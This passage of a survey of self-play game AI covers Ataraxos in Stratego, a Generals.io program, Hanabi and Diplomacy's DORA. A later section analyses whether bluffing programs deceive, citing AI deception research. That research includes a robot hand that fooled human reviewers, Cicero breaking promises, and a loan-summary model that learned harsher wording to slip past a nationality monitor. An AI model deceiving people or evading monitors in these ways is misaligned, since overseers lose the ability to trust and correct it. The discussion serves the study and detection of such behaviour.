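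*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2023 work with showing that learning with a strong penalty of this kind converges to a *quantal-response equilibrium*, in which players favour better actions but keep some randomness. Ataraxos uses large networks and sampled games, so the team had to find a workable schedule by experiment.

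Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to an energy reserve. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost most of its randomness, leaving it with little capacity to learn and often easy to exploit. The program learns little about a move it almost never plays in self-play. For instance, if it has stopped advancing weak pieces boldly, it will hardly ever discover that its opponent now retreats from every bold piece and that the bluff would work again. Weakening the penalty too slowly left the program's play underdeveloped.

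### Guessing the hidden pieces

Once the setup and move networks were final, the team trained a *belief network* to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, using self-play games in which every piece's true identity is recorded. The network guesses the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account so that it can avoid placing the Marshal twice. Each run produces one plausible arrangement, and likely arrangements come up more often than unlikely ones.

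Pluribus tracked every possible hand, but Ataraxos needs only a small sample of arrangements, so its search does not require more compute as the number of possibilities grows.

The guesses assume that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. The network has no information about how people play. To help it handle unfamiliar opponents, the team used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

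### Search as one more update

Before each move, Ataraxos takes these steps:

1. The belief network proposes a set of arrangements, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that is 50 arrangements.
2. For every combination of legal move and arrangement, the program plays the move and then 39 more, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each legal move.
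4. It applies one update of magnetic mirror descent to the move network's probabilities for the current position, and draws its move at random from the result.

This takes about 1.26 seconds on a single graphics processor, which is faster than people play.

The update in step 4 uses α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose the move network gives a safe move a probability of 90 per cent and a bluff 10 per cent, and the magnet gives them equal probabilities. If the search's value estimate is 0.02 higher for the bluff, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the probability of bluffing rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If the two estimates are equal, it rises only to 12 per cent, because the magnet pulls slightly towards an even split.

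Always picking the move with the highest estimated value would make play predictable, as it did in the three-card game, so Ataraxos uses the estimates to adjust its balanced mixture of moves without replacing it. Unlike Pluribus, it changes its strategy only for the arrangement of pieces it has, and relies on the move network to have learned a balance across the other arrangements it could have had.

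The search imitates a single training update, which limits how much it can improve the strategy, however much computing power it gets. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing from other search methods to remove this limit.

### What happens without each part

The team removed or weakened each part of the search to measure its value. They rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

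| Version | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| 10 moves deep instead of 40 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| 200 playouts instead of 1,000 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |
| No penalty for leaving the magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Uniform belief model | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| No penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Search adds 123 points, so on this scale the full program should score about 67 per cent against its own move network. Without the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy, search makes the program much weaker, and the move network alone should score about 89 per cent against it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then fits itself to quirks of the move network, which plays both sides in the playouts, and finds moves that fail against other opponents. With β at zero, little keeps the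 search close to the network's strategy, and under the formula the advantage of 0.02 in the earlier example would raise the probability of bluffing from 10 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent.

The uniform belief model guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent had arranged and moved them at random. Search with these guesses still beats no search, but it keeps less than half of the gain, though the wide intervals make that share uncertain. The team did not retune the other settings after each change, so the table shows how much each part matters within this design. A program built without one of the parts from the start might do better than the table suggests.

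### Twenty games against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world and 15 Dutch championships and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos online over three weeks, with time to prepare between games. The organizers told him the program would not adapt to his play, so he knew any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

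Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 per cent with draws counted as half. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, said that margins between top players are usually very thin because everyone has to take risks. Vincent de Boer, who had advised the DeepNash team, thought the arrangement was a large handicap for Ataraxos because only Niemeijer could adapt.

If Ataraxos and its opponent were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 series. Assuming only that the games were independent, a 95 per cent interval for its share of decisive games runs from about 70 per cent to nearly 100. So even on the simplest calculation, the 20 games show that Ataraxos was better, but not precisely by how much.

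The games were not independent, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge. What Niemeijer learned during the series should have helped him in later games, which makes the result more impressive. But if he misjudged the program and repeated the same mistaken plan in several games, those games would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Even if the series were worth only half as many games, seven or eight wins without a loss would still be unlikely between equal players.

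Niemeijer's 20 games were too few to test whether a determined opponent could eventually find a reliable way to beat Ataraxos. The professionals who played Libratus had 120,000 hands in which to look for weaknesses. Nobody has measured how exploitable Ataraxos is, and the size of Stratego makes an exact measurement as impractical as it was for DeepNash.

### Other opponents and a shorter game

Visitors to the Stratego world championship in August 2025 played 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos, which won 38 and lost 2. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the same event two years earlier. The two programs faced different opponents, who weren't matched for strength, but Ataraxos's record makes it less likely that its style just happened to trouble Niemeijer. Results against older Stratego programs don't help compare the two, because Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five,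 and DeepNash had done about as well.

Barrage Stratego, a variant with only eight pieces on each side, provided longer series. Games are shorter and riskier, and good play involves more bluffing. The belief network was not ready when these matches began, so the move network first played without search:

| Opponent (world ranking) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
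| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Each of the three opponents had won the Barrage world championship twice. Ataraxos scored 55 per cent in its first series against Niemeijer. With search, it scored 67 per cent in the second, although he had by then played 50 games against the same setup network. If the games are treated as independent, a player equal to Niemeijer would do at least as well as Ataraxos did in the first series more than a quarter of the time, but would match the second result only about once in 100 series.

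The same methods also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

### Cost

Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepNash:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million–$4.5 million | under $8,000 |

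Training the setup and move networks took 16 Nvidia H100 processors one week, and the belief network took four processors four days. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, and each game cost roughly a fifteenth as much. The low cost per game is largely due to a simulator the team built to run entirely on graphics processors and update about 10 million board positions a second. The $8,000 covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that led to it. DeepNash's figure is also for a single run, so the two are comparable in that respect.

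### How it plays

Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces hard to read because its moves reveal less about their ranks than human moves do. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but it also used others that people consider much too risky and took gambles that struck them as arrogant. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of its creators, says that a person may be alarmed when a valuable piece is exposed, but Ataraxos doesn't give away its secrets by overreacting.

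Ataraxos's setups are less predictable than human ones. It often puts strong pieces near the front, Bombs in the two forward rows, and the Flag in a back corner, which people find hard to defend. About a third of the time, it doesn't fully surround the Flag with Bombs. It keeps its Scouts longer than people do. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses the opponent's pieces, which some players consider rude.

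Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky" to its opponents, always having the right piece in the right place. A program that keeps many possibilities open would give this impression, since an opponent sees only the piece that a battle reveals, not the others that could have been there. Sokota and colleagues do not report how often the program bluffed or how often its bluffs worked, but they have published the 20 games against Niemeijer, so others could count the bluffs in those.

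### A simpler program for Generals.io

Another program suggests that self-play can succeed in a large game of hidden information without a belief network or search. In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's "general". Each sees only the squares next to their own territory, although a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army. Players can disguise an attack by feinting on one side and moving unseen on the other.

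Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common learning method that makes successful actions more likely while limiting the size of each update. A bonus for random play served the same purpose as Ataraxos's magnet. The program learned only from wins and losses, without human games, and always played against the current version of itself.

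It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. It had 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu. These records are much longer than Ataraxos's in Stratego, and they make a strong case that the program is better than any person at the game as people normally play it. However, because players move every half second, some of the advantage may come from speed and accuracy rather than strategy.

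An earlier Generals.io program by Straka and Schmid needed much more help. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, it began by imitating 16,320 human games. Self-play then made its style extremely aggressive, and good defenders could beat it. To correct this, the developers added rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and made it play against a small pool of its own earlier versions. The new program dropped the imitation, the added rewards and the pool. It beat the old one in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

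The extra rewards mainly saved time. In a smaller experiment, programs that received them led those that didn't by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. The new program kept one aid, which was to start the two generals only two to six squares apart early in training, because a network playing at random would almost never find a distant one. The distance grew as the network improved.

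Straka and colleagues also question whether the schedule for reducing randomness and step size has to be as exact as the Ataraxos team thought. They tried three combinations of schedules, got similar results, and suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the curve. They ran each combination only once, so the evidence is weak, and it does not contradict the finding that fading the penalty too fast does damage.

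The network seems to have developed something like a belief about the hidden general's location, although it was never trained to report one. The researchers tracked the focus of one of its 56 attention heads, which determine what information the network combines. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, the head focused on the correct block of nine squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. The researchers caution that this does not prove the network uses the information when it chooses a move.

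### Where this kind of training still struggles

Random play makes learning noisy. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan and Farina illustrate this with matching pennies. If the first player chooses heads and the second player chooses at random, heads wins 1 or loses 1. PPO's usual method credits heads with that result, although on average heads is worth no more than tails. This noise fades in a game like chess as both sides settle on their best moves, but in games with hidden information good play stays random, so the noise remains even if the program's estimates of each position are perfect.

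Their remedy is to average over all the actions a player might have taken later, instead of using only the one taken. The values come from a network that is given the hidden information during training. In medium-sized games, this reduced exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with well-tuned alternatives, including magnetic mirror descent.

No-limit poker poses a further difficulty because a hand can be worth anything from a few chips to a whole stack. Earlier self-play programs handled this by restricting the bets they considered. Fan and Farina report that their method beat Slumbot without search or a preset list of raise sizes, but Slumbot is much weaker than the strongest poker programs.

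Long games with rare rewards are harder still. Lanier and colleagues built versions of Kuhn poker in which a player bets or folds by walking across a grid to a particular square. The strategy is as simple as before, but a program that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to discover it. They found that training worked much better when some games began from positions that competent players had reached. Their experiments used artificial data, but they propose taking such positions from records of human play.

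This shortcut can teach the wrong strategy when information is hidden. In the three-card game, suppose many training games begin just after a bet, and only one in ten of those recorded bets was a bluff. A caller who learns from these games will always fold, and the bettor cannot correct the mistake by bluffing more, because the cards behind those bets are already fixed. In the full game, such a caller loses to anyone who bluffs with every queen. Lanier and colleagues largely avoid the problem by telling the program which games began from a recorded position. The program can then practise on both kinds of game but play using only the strategy it learned for complete games.

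## Judging whether a bluffing program deceives

Researchers define deception in several ways, and the definitions differ on whether bluffing counts. One hand of the three-card game is enough to compare them. The bettor bets with a queen, and the caller folds a king, the better card. Both players are using their equilibrium strategies, so the bettor bluffs with a queen half the time and the caller calls half the time.

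### Three verdicts on one bluff

The broadest definition of deception is based only on behaviour. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals itself. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball using the approval of human reviewers, who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the reviewers approved. Park and colleagues call this deception even though the program had no explicit awareness of the reviewers.

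The bluff with the queen fits their definition. The bet makes a queen look more like an ace, and the program makes such bets regularly because training produced a strategy that includes them. They list Pluribus's recorded bluff against professionals as a case of learned deception. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, also counts bluffing as deceptive behaviour, even when it is the best strategy in game-theoretic terms.

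Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a stricter definition, under which a deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain how to test for belief and intention from behaviour alone. A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. A player intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one strategy over another, so it would not mind switching if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

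One example is a small war game with two players. The first, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the second player then decides whether to attack, which benefits that player only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, a weak signaller defends because this gets it 2 points, whereas retreating would lead to an attack and get it only 1.

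This case meets all the conditions. The second player has a false belief, because it holds back just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. The signaller does not share that belief, since it would defend whether strong or weak. It also intends the result, because a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 if the second player were certain to hold back.

A bet with the queen is harder to judge. A caller who folds acts as though the card were an ace, and would have called after seeing a queen, so the caller has a false belief that the bettor does not share. But the caller chose at random, and a caller who happened to call would have a true belief by the same test without knowing anything more. The bettor's intention is also unclear at equilibrium, where a bluff and a check both earn zero and the bettor has no reason to prefer either. Against a caller who folds six times in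 ten, a bluff earns 0.20 on average and a check earns nothing, so the hope of a fold explains the bet. The definition therefore applies most clearly when the players are away from equilibrium, and at equilibrium the answer depends on how one treats the tie between bluffing and checking.

One could also deny that the bluff is deception. The rules allow it, the opponent expects it, and the program only chooses among its actions with certain probabilities. A bet also asserts nothing, whereas a player in the card game Bluff puts cards face down and claims that they are all of a particular rank. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses that game to study language models because deception in it is "a concrete false claim about private information". A bet doesn't promise anything either, whereas players can make promises in their Diplomacy messages, and Park and colleagues found that Meta's program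 Cicero broke the ones it made.

Perolat and colleagues give a caution that supports part of this view, though they do not argue for it. They say they describe DeepNash's play "in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it", using terms such as "deception" and "bluffing". A few pages later they write that DeepNash was "pretending" that a Scout was the Marshal. Their caution implies that these words describe how the play looks to a person and are not evidence of a plan inside the network.

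A bet with a weak hand is a bluff because the player also makes that bet with strong hands, so it looks like a sign of strength. Randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The first player in von Neumann's poker model bluffs even though the hand alone determines the action, and players of rock-paper-scissors randomize without bluffing. The argument from the rules is better than the one from randomness, but it bears mainly on whether a bluff wrongs anyone. A bluff can still deceive players who accepted the rules, just as a magician's trick fools people who have agreed to be fooled.

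### What the caller believes

The caller's belief can be calculated exactly. Before the bet, the caller gives the ace a probability of 1/2. The bettor bets every ace and half the queens, so by Bayes' rule

P(ace | bet) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

This belief is correct on average, because two of every three bets come from aces. But in a hand where the bettor is bluffing, there is no ace, and the caller has moved from 1/2 to 2/3. A common way to measure the error is to square the distance between the belief and the truth, counting the truth as 1 for an ace and 0 for a queen:

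| Hand | Share of hands | Belief in an ace afterwards | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, bet | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Queen, bet | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Queen, checked | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Averaged over all hands, the caller's error falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Counting only the hands with a bet, it still falls to 0.22. The bettor's actions make the caller better informed overall, but worse informed in one hand out of four.

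Both sides can therefore cite the same calculation. Someone who denies that the bettor deceives can say that the caller has no false belief about the strategy and that 2/3 is the right probability to hold after a bet. Someone who calls it deception can reply that every bluff moves the caller away from the truth. The first is comparing the equilibrium strategy with betting every hand, which would give the caller no information and leave the error at 0.25, while the second is comparing it with honest betting, which would reduce the error to zero. The equilibrium strategy is more informative than betting every hand, but it conceals something that honest betting would reveal.

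The strategy earns more than honest play because its aces win called bets. The caller has good reason to doubt that the bettor holds an ace, so the strategy's profit does not depend on the caller being wrong. If deception requires a gain from a false belief, a bluff that wins a fold meets that requirement in that hand, but it is less clear that the strategy as a whole does.

The defence is weaker when the caller is a person who misjudges the bluffing rate. Someone who thinks only one bet in ten is a bluff gives the ace a probability of 0.90 after a bet, instead of 0.67, and folds every time. Their average error over the hands with a bet is 0.28, worse than if they had ignored the bet and stayed at 1/2. Anyone who thinks fewer than one bet in six is a bluff would also have a smaller error if they ignored the bet. Such a person has a lasting false belief about how the program plays, and every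 bluff succeeds because of it.

The equilibrium bettor still gains nothing overall from this mistake. Its bluffs win more, but its aces no longer win a called bet, so the average stays at 0.75 a hand. The program also did nothing to create the false belief, which the person already held. A different program might detect that the person always folds and start betting every queen, which would earn 1.00 a hand. The case for calling that program deceptive would be much stronger, because it would be exploiting a particular person's error. In full-scale poker and Stratego, many mistakes do hurt the person who makes them, so an equilibrium program can profit from people's misjudgements without trying to detect them.

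### Changing the opponent, the card and the payoff

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt distinctions from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but by instinct. In *tactical* deception, an entity acts in order to affect someone else's mental state. The paper's example is a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold, and who would act differently if they saw the opponent differently.

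A poker program that bluffs may not be deceiving in the way a human player does. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation, which is simpler, becomes more likely. Researchers can test a program in the same way, by changing something that should matter to a deceiver and seeing whether the program's behaviour changes.

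The opponent is the easiest thing to change. Against a caller who never folds, every bluff with the queen loses 1, and a person would soon stop bluffing, but the equilibrium bettor still bluffs half the time it holds the queen. Pluribus and Ataraxos also play strategies that do not adapt to the person they face. Sokota and colleagues point out that the values in Ataraxos's search approximate the values of moves in self-play, whatever strategy the actual opponent is using. These programs would therefore fail a test for deception aimed at a particular victim. There is a good strategic reason to keep bluffing, because the opponent might start folding, so failing the test does not show that a program is as simple as a reflex.

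This result also bears on whether the program has beliefs and desires. Park and colleagues discuss a philosophical view on which a system has them if they are needed to explain its behaviour. It is natural to explain a bluff by saying that the program wants the pot and thinks the caller may fold, but this wrongly predicts that it will stop bluffing against someone who never folds. Saying that the program avoids strategies an opponent could exploit predicts its behaviour better, without referring to what this opponent thinks. Other philosophers require mental representations as well as suitable behaviour, so they would need to look inside the program to decide.

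A second test is to let the opponent see the card. A caller who can see the queen always calls, so the bluff no longer works. Whether the program stops bluffing depends on whether it can detect the change. A finished strategy for the three-card game has one entry for the queen, "bet half the time", and no way to record that the card is exposed. A program using it keeps bluffing until someone retrains it under the new rule.

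Stratego allows a better version of this test, because battles reveal pieces during normal play and the network's input records which ones the opponent has seen. A researcher could take a position in which Ataraxos chases a strong piece with a hidden Scout, mark the Scout as revealed, and compare the move probabilities before and after. If the chase stopped, the bluff would depend on the opponent not knowing that the piece is a Scout. The network might still have learned only that a revealed Scout should keep away from strong pieces, so the researcher would need to try many unfamiliar positions. The code for Ataraxos is public, so researchers could run these experiments.

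One can also change what the bluff is worth. In Kuhn's simplified poker, a player bluffing with the jack faces the king half the time. If the bet is more than twice the ante, bluffing does worse than giving up the pot, even against an opponent who always folds the queen, so training at those stakes would remove the bluff. Sahbane and colleagues made a more direct change in the war game. The signaller learned to defend even when weak under normal training, but it learned to retreat when weak if its action could not influence the other player during training. The game is tiny and the other player's strategy was fixed, but the comparison shows that the signaller learned the misleading action because it could change what the other player did.

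These last two results concern training, and a finished program can behave differently. Sahbane and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its strategy if its actions affected the world differently. A program that is still learning from self-play clearly fits this definition, but a finished network may not. Training can thus select bluffs because they change opponents' behaviour, although the finished network never predicts this effect. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* calls this kind of deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, *model-free*, and contrasts it with *model-based* deception, in which the agent targets another's process of inference.

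Smith and colleagues discuss a similar uncertainty about a model that summarizes loan applications. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned to hide information, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Before any investigation, the researchers expect it to be a habit because the task is so narrow. The same reasoning applies to a program that plays only poker or Stratego, but less strongly, since these games reward planning far more than summarizing does.

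### Predicting pieces and modelling minds

The name of Ataraxos's belief network can be misleading, because the network only predicts which pieces the opponent has. A model of the opponent's mind would have to represent things like what the opponent thinks Ataraxos's pieces are or what the opponent is trying to do.

Some definitions of deception require a model of the opponent's beliefs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) states that strategic deception requires representing other people's beliefs and how one might influence them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which studies agents that model one another, defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief" in its victim. A program could guess every hidden piece correctly without meeting either condition.

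The game programs contain some information about how they appear to others. Pluribus tracks the probability that an observer who knew its strategy would assign to each hand it might hold. DeepNash's information about how its pieces appear covers only what an opponent could deduce from the rules, so it is further from a model of another player's beliefs.

Ataraxos's input includes 12 grids, one for each type of piece, which give the probability, from the opponent's point of view, that each of Ataraxos's pieces is of that type. The calculation assumes that Ataraxos arranged and moved its pieces at random, so it ignores the reasons a player might have for a move. A hidden Scout that has chased a Colonel across the board therefore gets much the same probabilities as any other hidden piece that has moved. Other grids record the chase, and the network could learn to combine them into an estimate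 of how strong the Scout appears. But the grids contain nothing about who the opponent is, so they would be the same for a beginner and a world champion.

Search gives Ataraxos another way to account for what an opponent doesn't know. When it plays out a possible move, it uses the move network for both sides, and the simulated opponent sees only what a real one would see. If that opponent retreats from an unidentified piece, advancing a Scout scores well. Ataraxos can therefore favour a move that works only because the opponent lacks information, even though no part of the program explicitly represents what the opponent believes.

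Researchers can test whether a network has learned more than its designers put in by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular quantity from the network's internal activity. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) with a language-model-style network they had trained on records of poker hands. Their probes recovered the rank of a hand and its *equity*, roughly its expected share of the pot, although nobody had explicitly taught the network either one. They also found internal patterns that correlate with the theoretical probabilities of the game's hidden states.

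This is evidence that a network can develop its own estimates of hidden facts, but it does not show that a bluffing program models its opponent's beliefs. The network learned from recorded hands, not self-play. It estimated the state of the game rather than the opponent's beliefs, as the Generals.io program seems to have done when researchers found an estimate of the hidden general's location. Kamel and colleagues also relied mainly on nonlinear probes, which can do some of the computation themselves, and a probe alone cannot show that the network uses the information it detects.

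A more direct study would look inside the program for an estimate of what the opponent believes about its pieces. In Ataraxos, a researcher could run the belief network from the opponent's seat to calculate what a well-informed opponent should think a hidden Scout is. A probe could then test whether the move network contains the same estimate. If it did, the researcher could alter the estimate so that the Scout seemed already exposed. If the bluff then stopped, that would show that the network uses something like a model of an opponent's beliefs. That opponent would still be a copy of Ataraxos, so the result would not show that the network understands people.

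### The same method with a shared score

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in ascending order. On each turn, a player gives a teammate limited information about that teammate's cards, discards a card, or tries to add one to a stack. The team shares a single score of up to 25.

Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to train programs for Hanabi. With every player using search, the two-player program averaged 24.65 points and scored perfectly in 78 per cent of 10,000 games, while the five-player version averaged 24.41 and scored perfectly in 58 per cent. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, so they could hardly score this well unless they learned something useful from their teammates' actions. In Stratego, the same approach produced moves that reveal little about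 a piece and sometimes suggest something false about it.

A change to the three-card game shows why the payoff has this effect. Suppose the caller has to guess the bettor's card, and both players score 1 for a correct guess. The bettor then does best by making the two cards easy to tell apart, for example by betting every ace and checking every queen. After a bet, the caller's belief in an ace rises from 1/2 to 1, and the error disappears. Betting every queen and checking every ace would work just as well, as long as the caller learned the same code. A bet has no fixed meaning for the learning algorithm, which favours whatever use of it raises the score.

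The contrast between the two games is good evidence that bluffing comes from the incentives in a game rather than from a general tendency of the training method to mislead. Players bluff when they have hidden information and opposed interests, and when they gain by acting the same way with strong and weak holdings. In *dou dizhu*, two players team up against a third without talking, so they have reason both to inform each other and to mislead their opponent, and a single card can do both.

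The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the Hanabi and Stratego programs are separate networks with different designs and settings, and the games differ in much more than who shares the score. Hanabi's rules also forbid false clues, so a program can only choose which true clue to give. The scores alone do not show what signals the players developed. Even when players share a score, a clue could give a teammate a false belief that still leads them to play the right card.

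Cooperating in Hanabi also doesn't show that a program can't deceive. Informing a teammate and misleading an opponent both depend on how one player's actions change what another player does. Sahbane and colleagues found this in a second game, in which a signaller sees a number and sends a message to a player who must guess it. The signaller usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong one. When they removed the signaller's influence over the other player during training, it had no reason to send false messages, but it also didn't learn to send useful ones. A different method, which checked each new strategy and rejected the deceptive ones, left it with the best honest strategy. That check tested all six possible situations in the game, and Stratego has far too many to test this way.

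## Where human data was needed: Diplomacy

The Hanabi programs scored well with teammates that used the same signals, but a person joining the game would not know them. This kind of mismatch can matter a lot in Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Self-play alone produced a program that beat leading players at a two-player version, but the programs that did best against people in the full game all learned from human data.

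In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are *supply centres*. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and anyone who controls 18 wins. On every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Because all units are equally strong, an attack on a defended region normally fails without support, so players need allies. They negotiate in private before each turn, but nothing enforces their agreements, and only one of them can win outright. In *no-press Diplomacy*, players can communicate only through their moves.

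Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then gives each player a share of the score equal to the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres, the player with 10 scores 100/318, or 31 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

### Two conventions that do not mix

Suppose two players, North and South, can take a region from a third if one of them attacks and the other supports the attack. If they succeed, each gains 1 and the third player loses 2. If both attack or both support, nothing happens. The gains and losses always add up to zero, yet North and South have a common interest, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game.

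| | South supports | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North attacks | 1 each | 0 each |
| North supports | 0 each | 1 each |

North always attacking and South always supporting is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Self-play will usually find one of these conventions, but which one depends on chance. If South supports with probability q, North earns q by attacking and 1 − q by supporting. Training therefore pushes North towards attacking whenever q is above one half, which makes supporting more attractive to South. A slight initial lean towards one convention can grow until both copies of the program always follow it.

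Now suppose the human convention is that North attacks, while the program has learned that South does. If the program plays North with a human ally, both support and neither attacks. They earn nothing, although each followed an equilibrium strategy. More self-play would not correct this, because copies of the program already earn the maximum with each other. If a game contained ten such choices and training settled each one at random, the program would match the human convention on all ten in only about one of every 1,000 training runs.

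Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. In Kuhn poker, it does not matter which of the first player's equilibrium strategies self-play finds, because they all earn the same against an equilibrium opponent and at least that much against anyone else.

### DORA, trained from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built a program called DORA that used no human games. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a single turn, far too many to compare. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate how good a position is for each player. On each turn of a training game, it takes these steps:

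1. The proposal network supplies up to 50 likely combinations of orders for each player.
2. Regret matching, the rule used in CFR, finds an approximate equilibrium among them, using the other network's estimates of the positions one turn later.
3. The program changes the orders of neighbouring units in the best combinations, and adds any new combination that does clearly better.
4. It trains the proposal network to suggest the equilibrium's orders, and the other network to predict the equilibrium's value.

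Step 3 is necessary because good orders can be extremely rare. In one game, a French army deep in enemy territory looked safe, but two of Austria's roughly four million combinations of orders would drive it out. An earlier version of the program never considered either, but human players found them quickly.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA without the problem of alliances by using a popular variant in which only France and Austria play, with the same map and rules. After about a week of training on 192 graphics processors, DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked player on the website webDiplomacy. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored a corrected 66 per cent as France, which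 is considered much harder to play.

A program trained to exploit DORA won 90.5 per cent of games against it, or 85.8 per cent when DORA searched for additional orders during play. As with the older poker programs, DORA's good results against people were poor evidence that it was hard to exploit.

For the seven-player game, the team trained a separate version of DORA and compared it with programs that had learned from people. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot adds a search to networks trained on human games. A third program started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play, but during training it considered only moves proposed by the original human-trained network. In each test, one copy of a program played against six copies of another:

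| Six opponents | One DipNet | One SearchBot | One DORA | One human-initialized program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 0.0% | 1.1% | – | 3.2% |
| DipNet | – | 49.4% | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| SearchBot | 0.8% | – | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| Human-initialized program | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | – |

Every program trained on human data scored very poorly against six DORAs. A single DORA also scored below an equal share, 14.3 per cent, against six SearchBots. It scored above average against six DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them. DORA therefore had some success against human-like players, but it played far better among copies of itself.

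Poor training alone does not explain these results. The seven-player DORA had a smaller network than the two-player version, and its games took four to five times as long to simulate. But if it had just been weak, the other programs should have done well against six copies of it. More direct evidence comes from a second DORA, which the team trained by the same method from a different random seed. Both versions were skilled and neither had seen a human game, but they worked badly together. One copy of the original scored only 7.5 per cent against six copies of the new version, and one copy of the new version scored 3.2 per cent against six originals.

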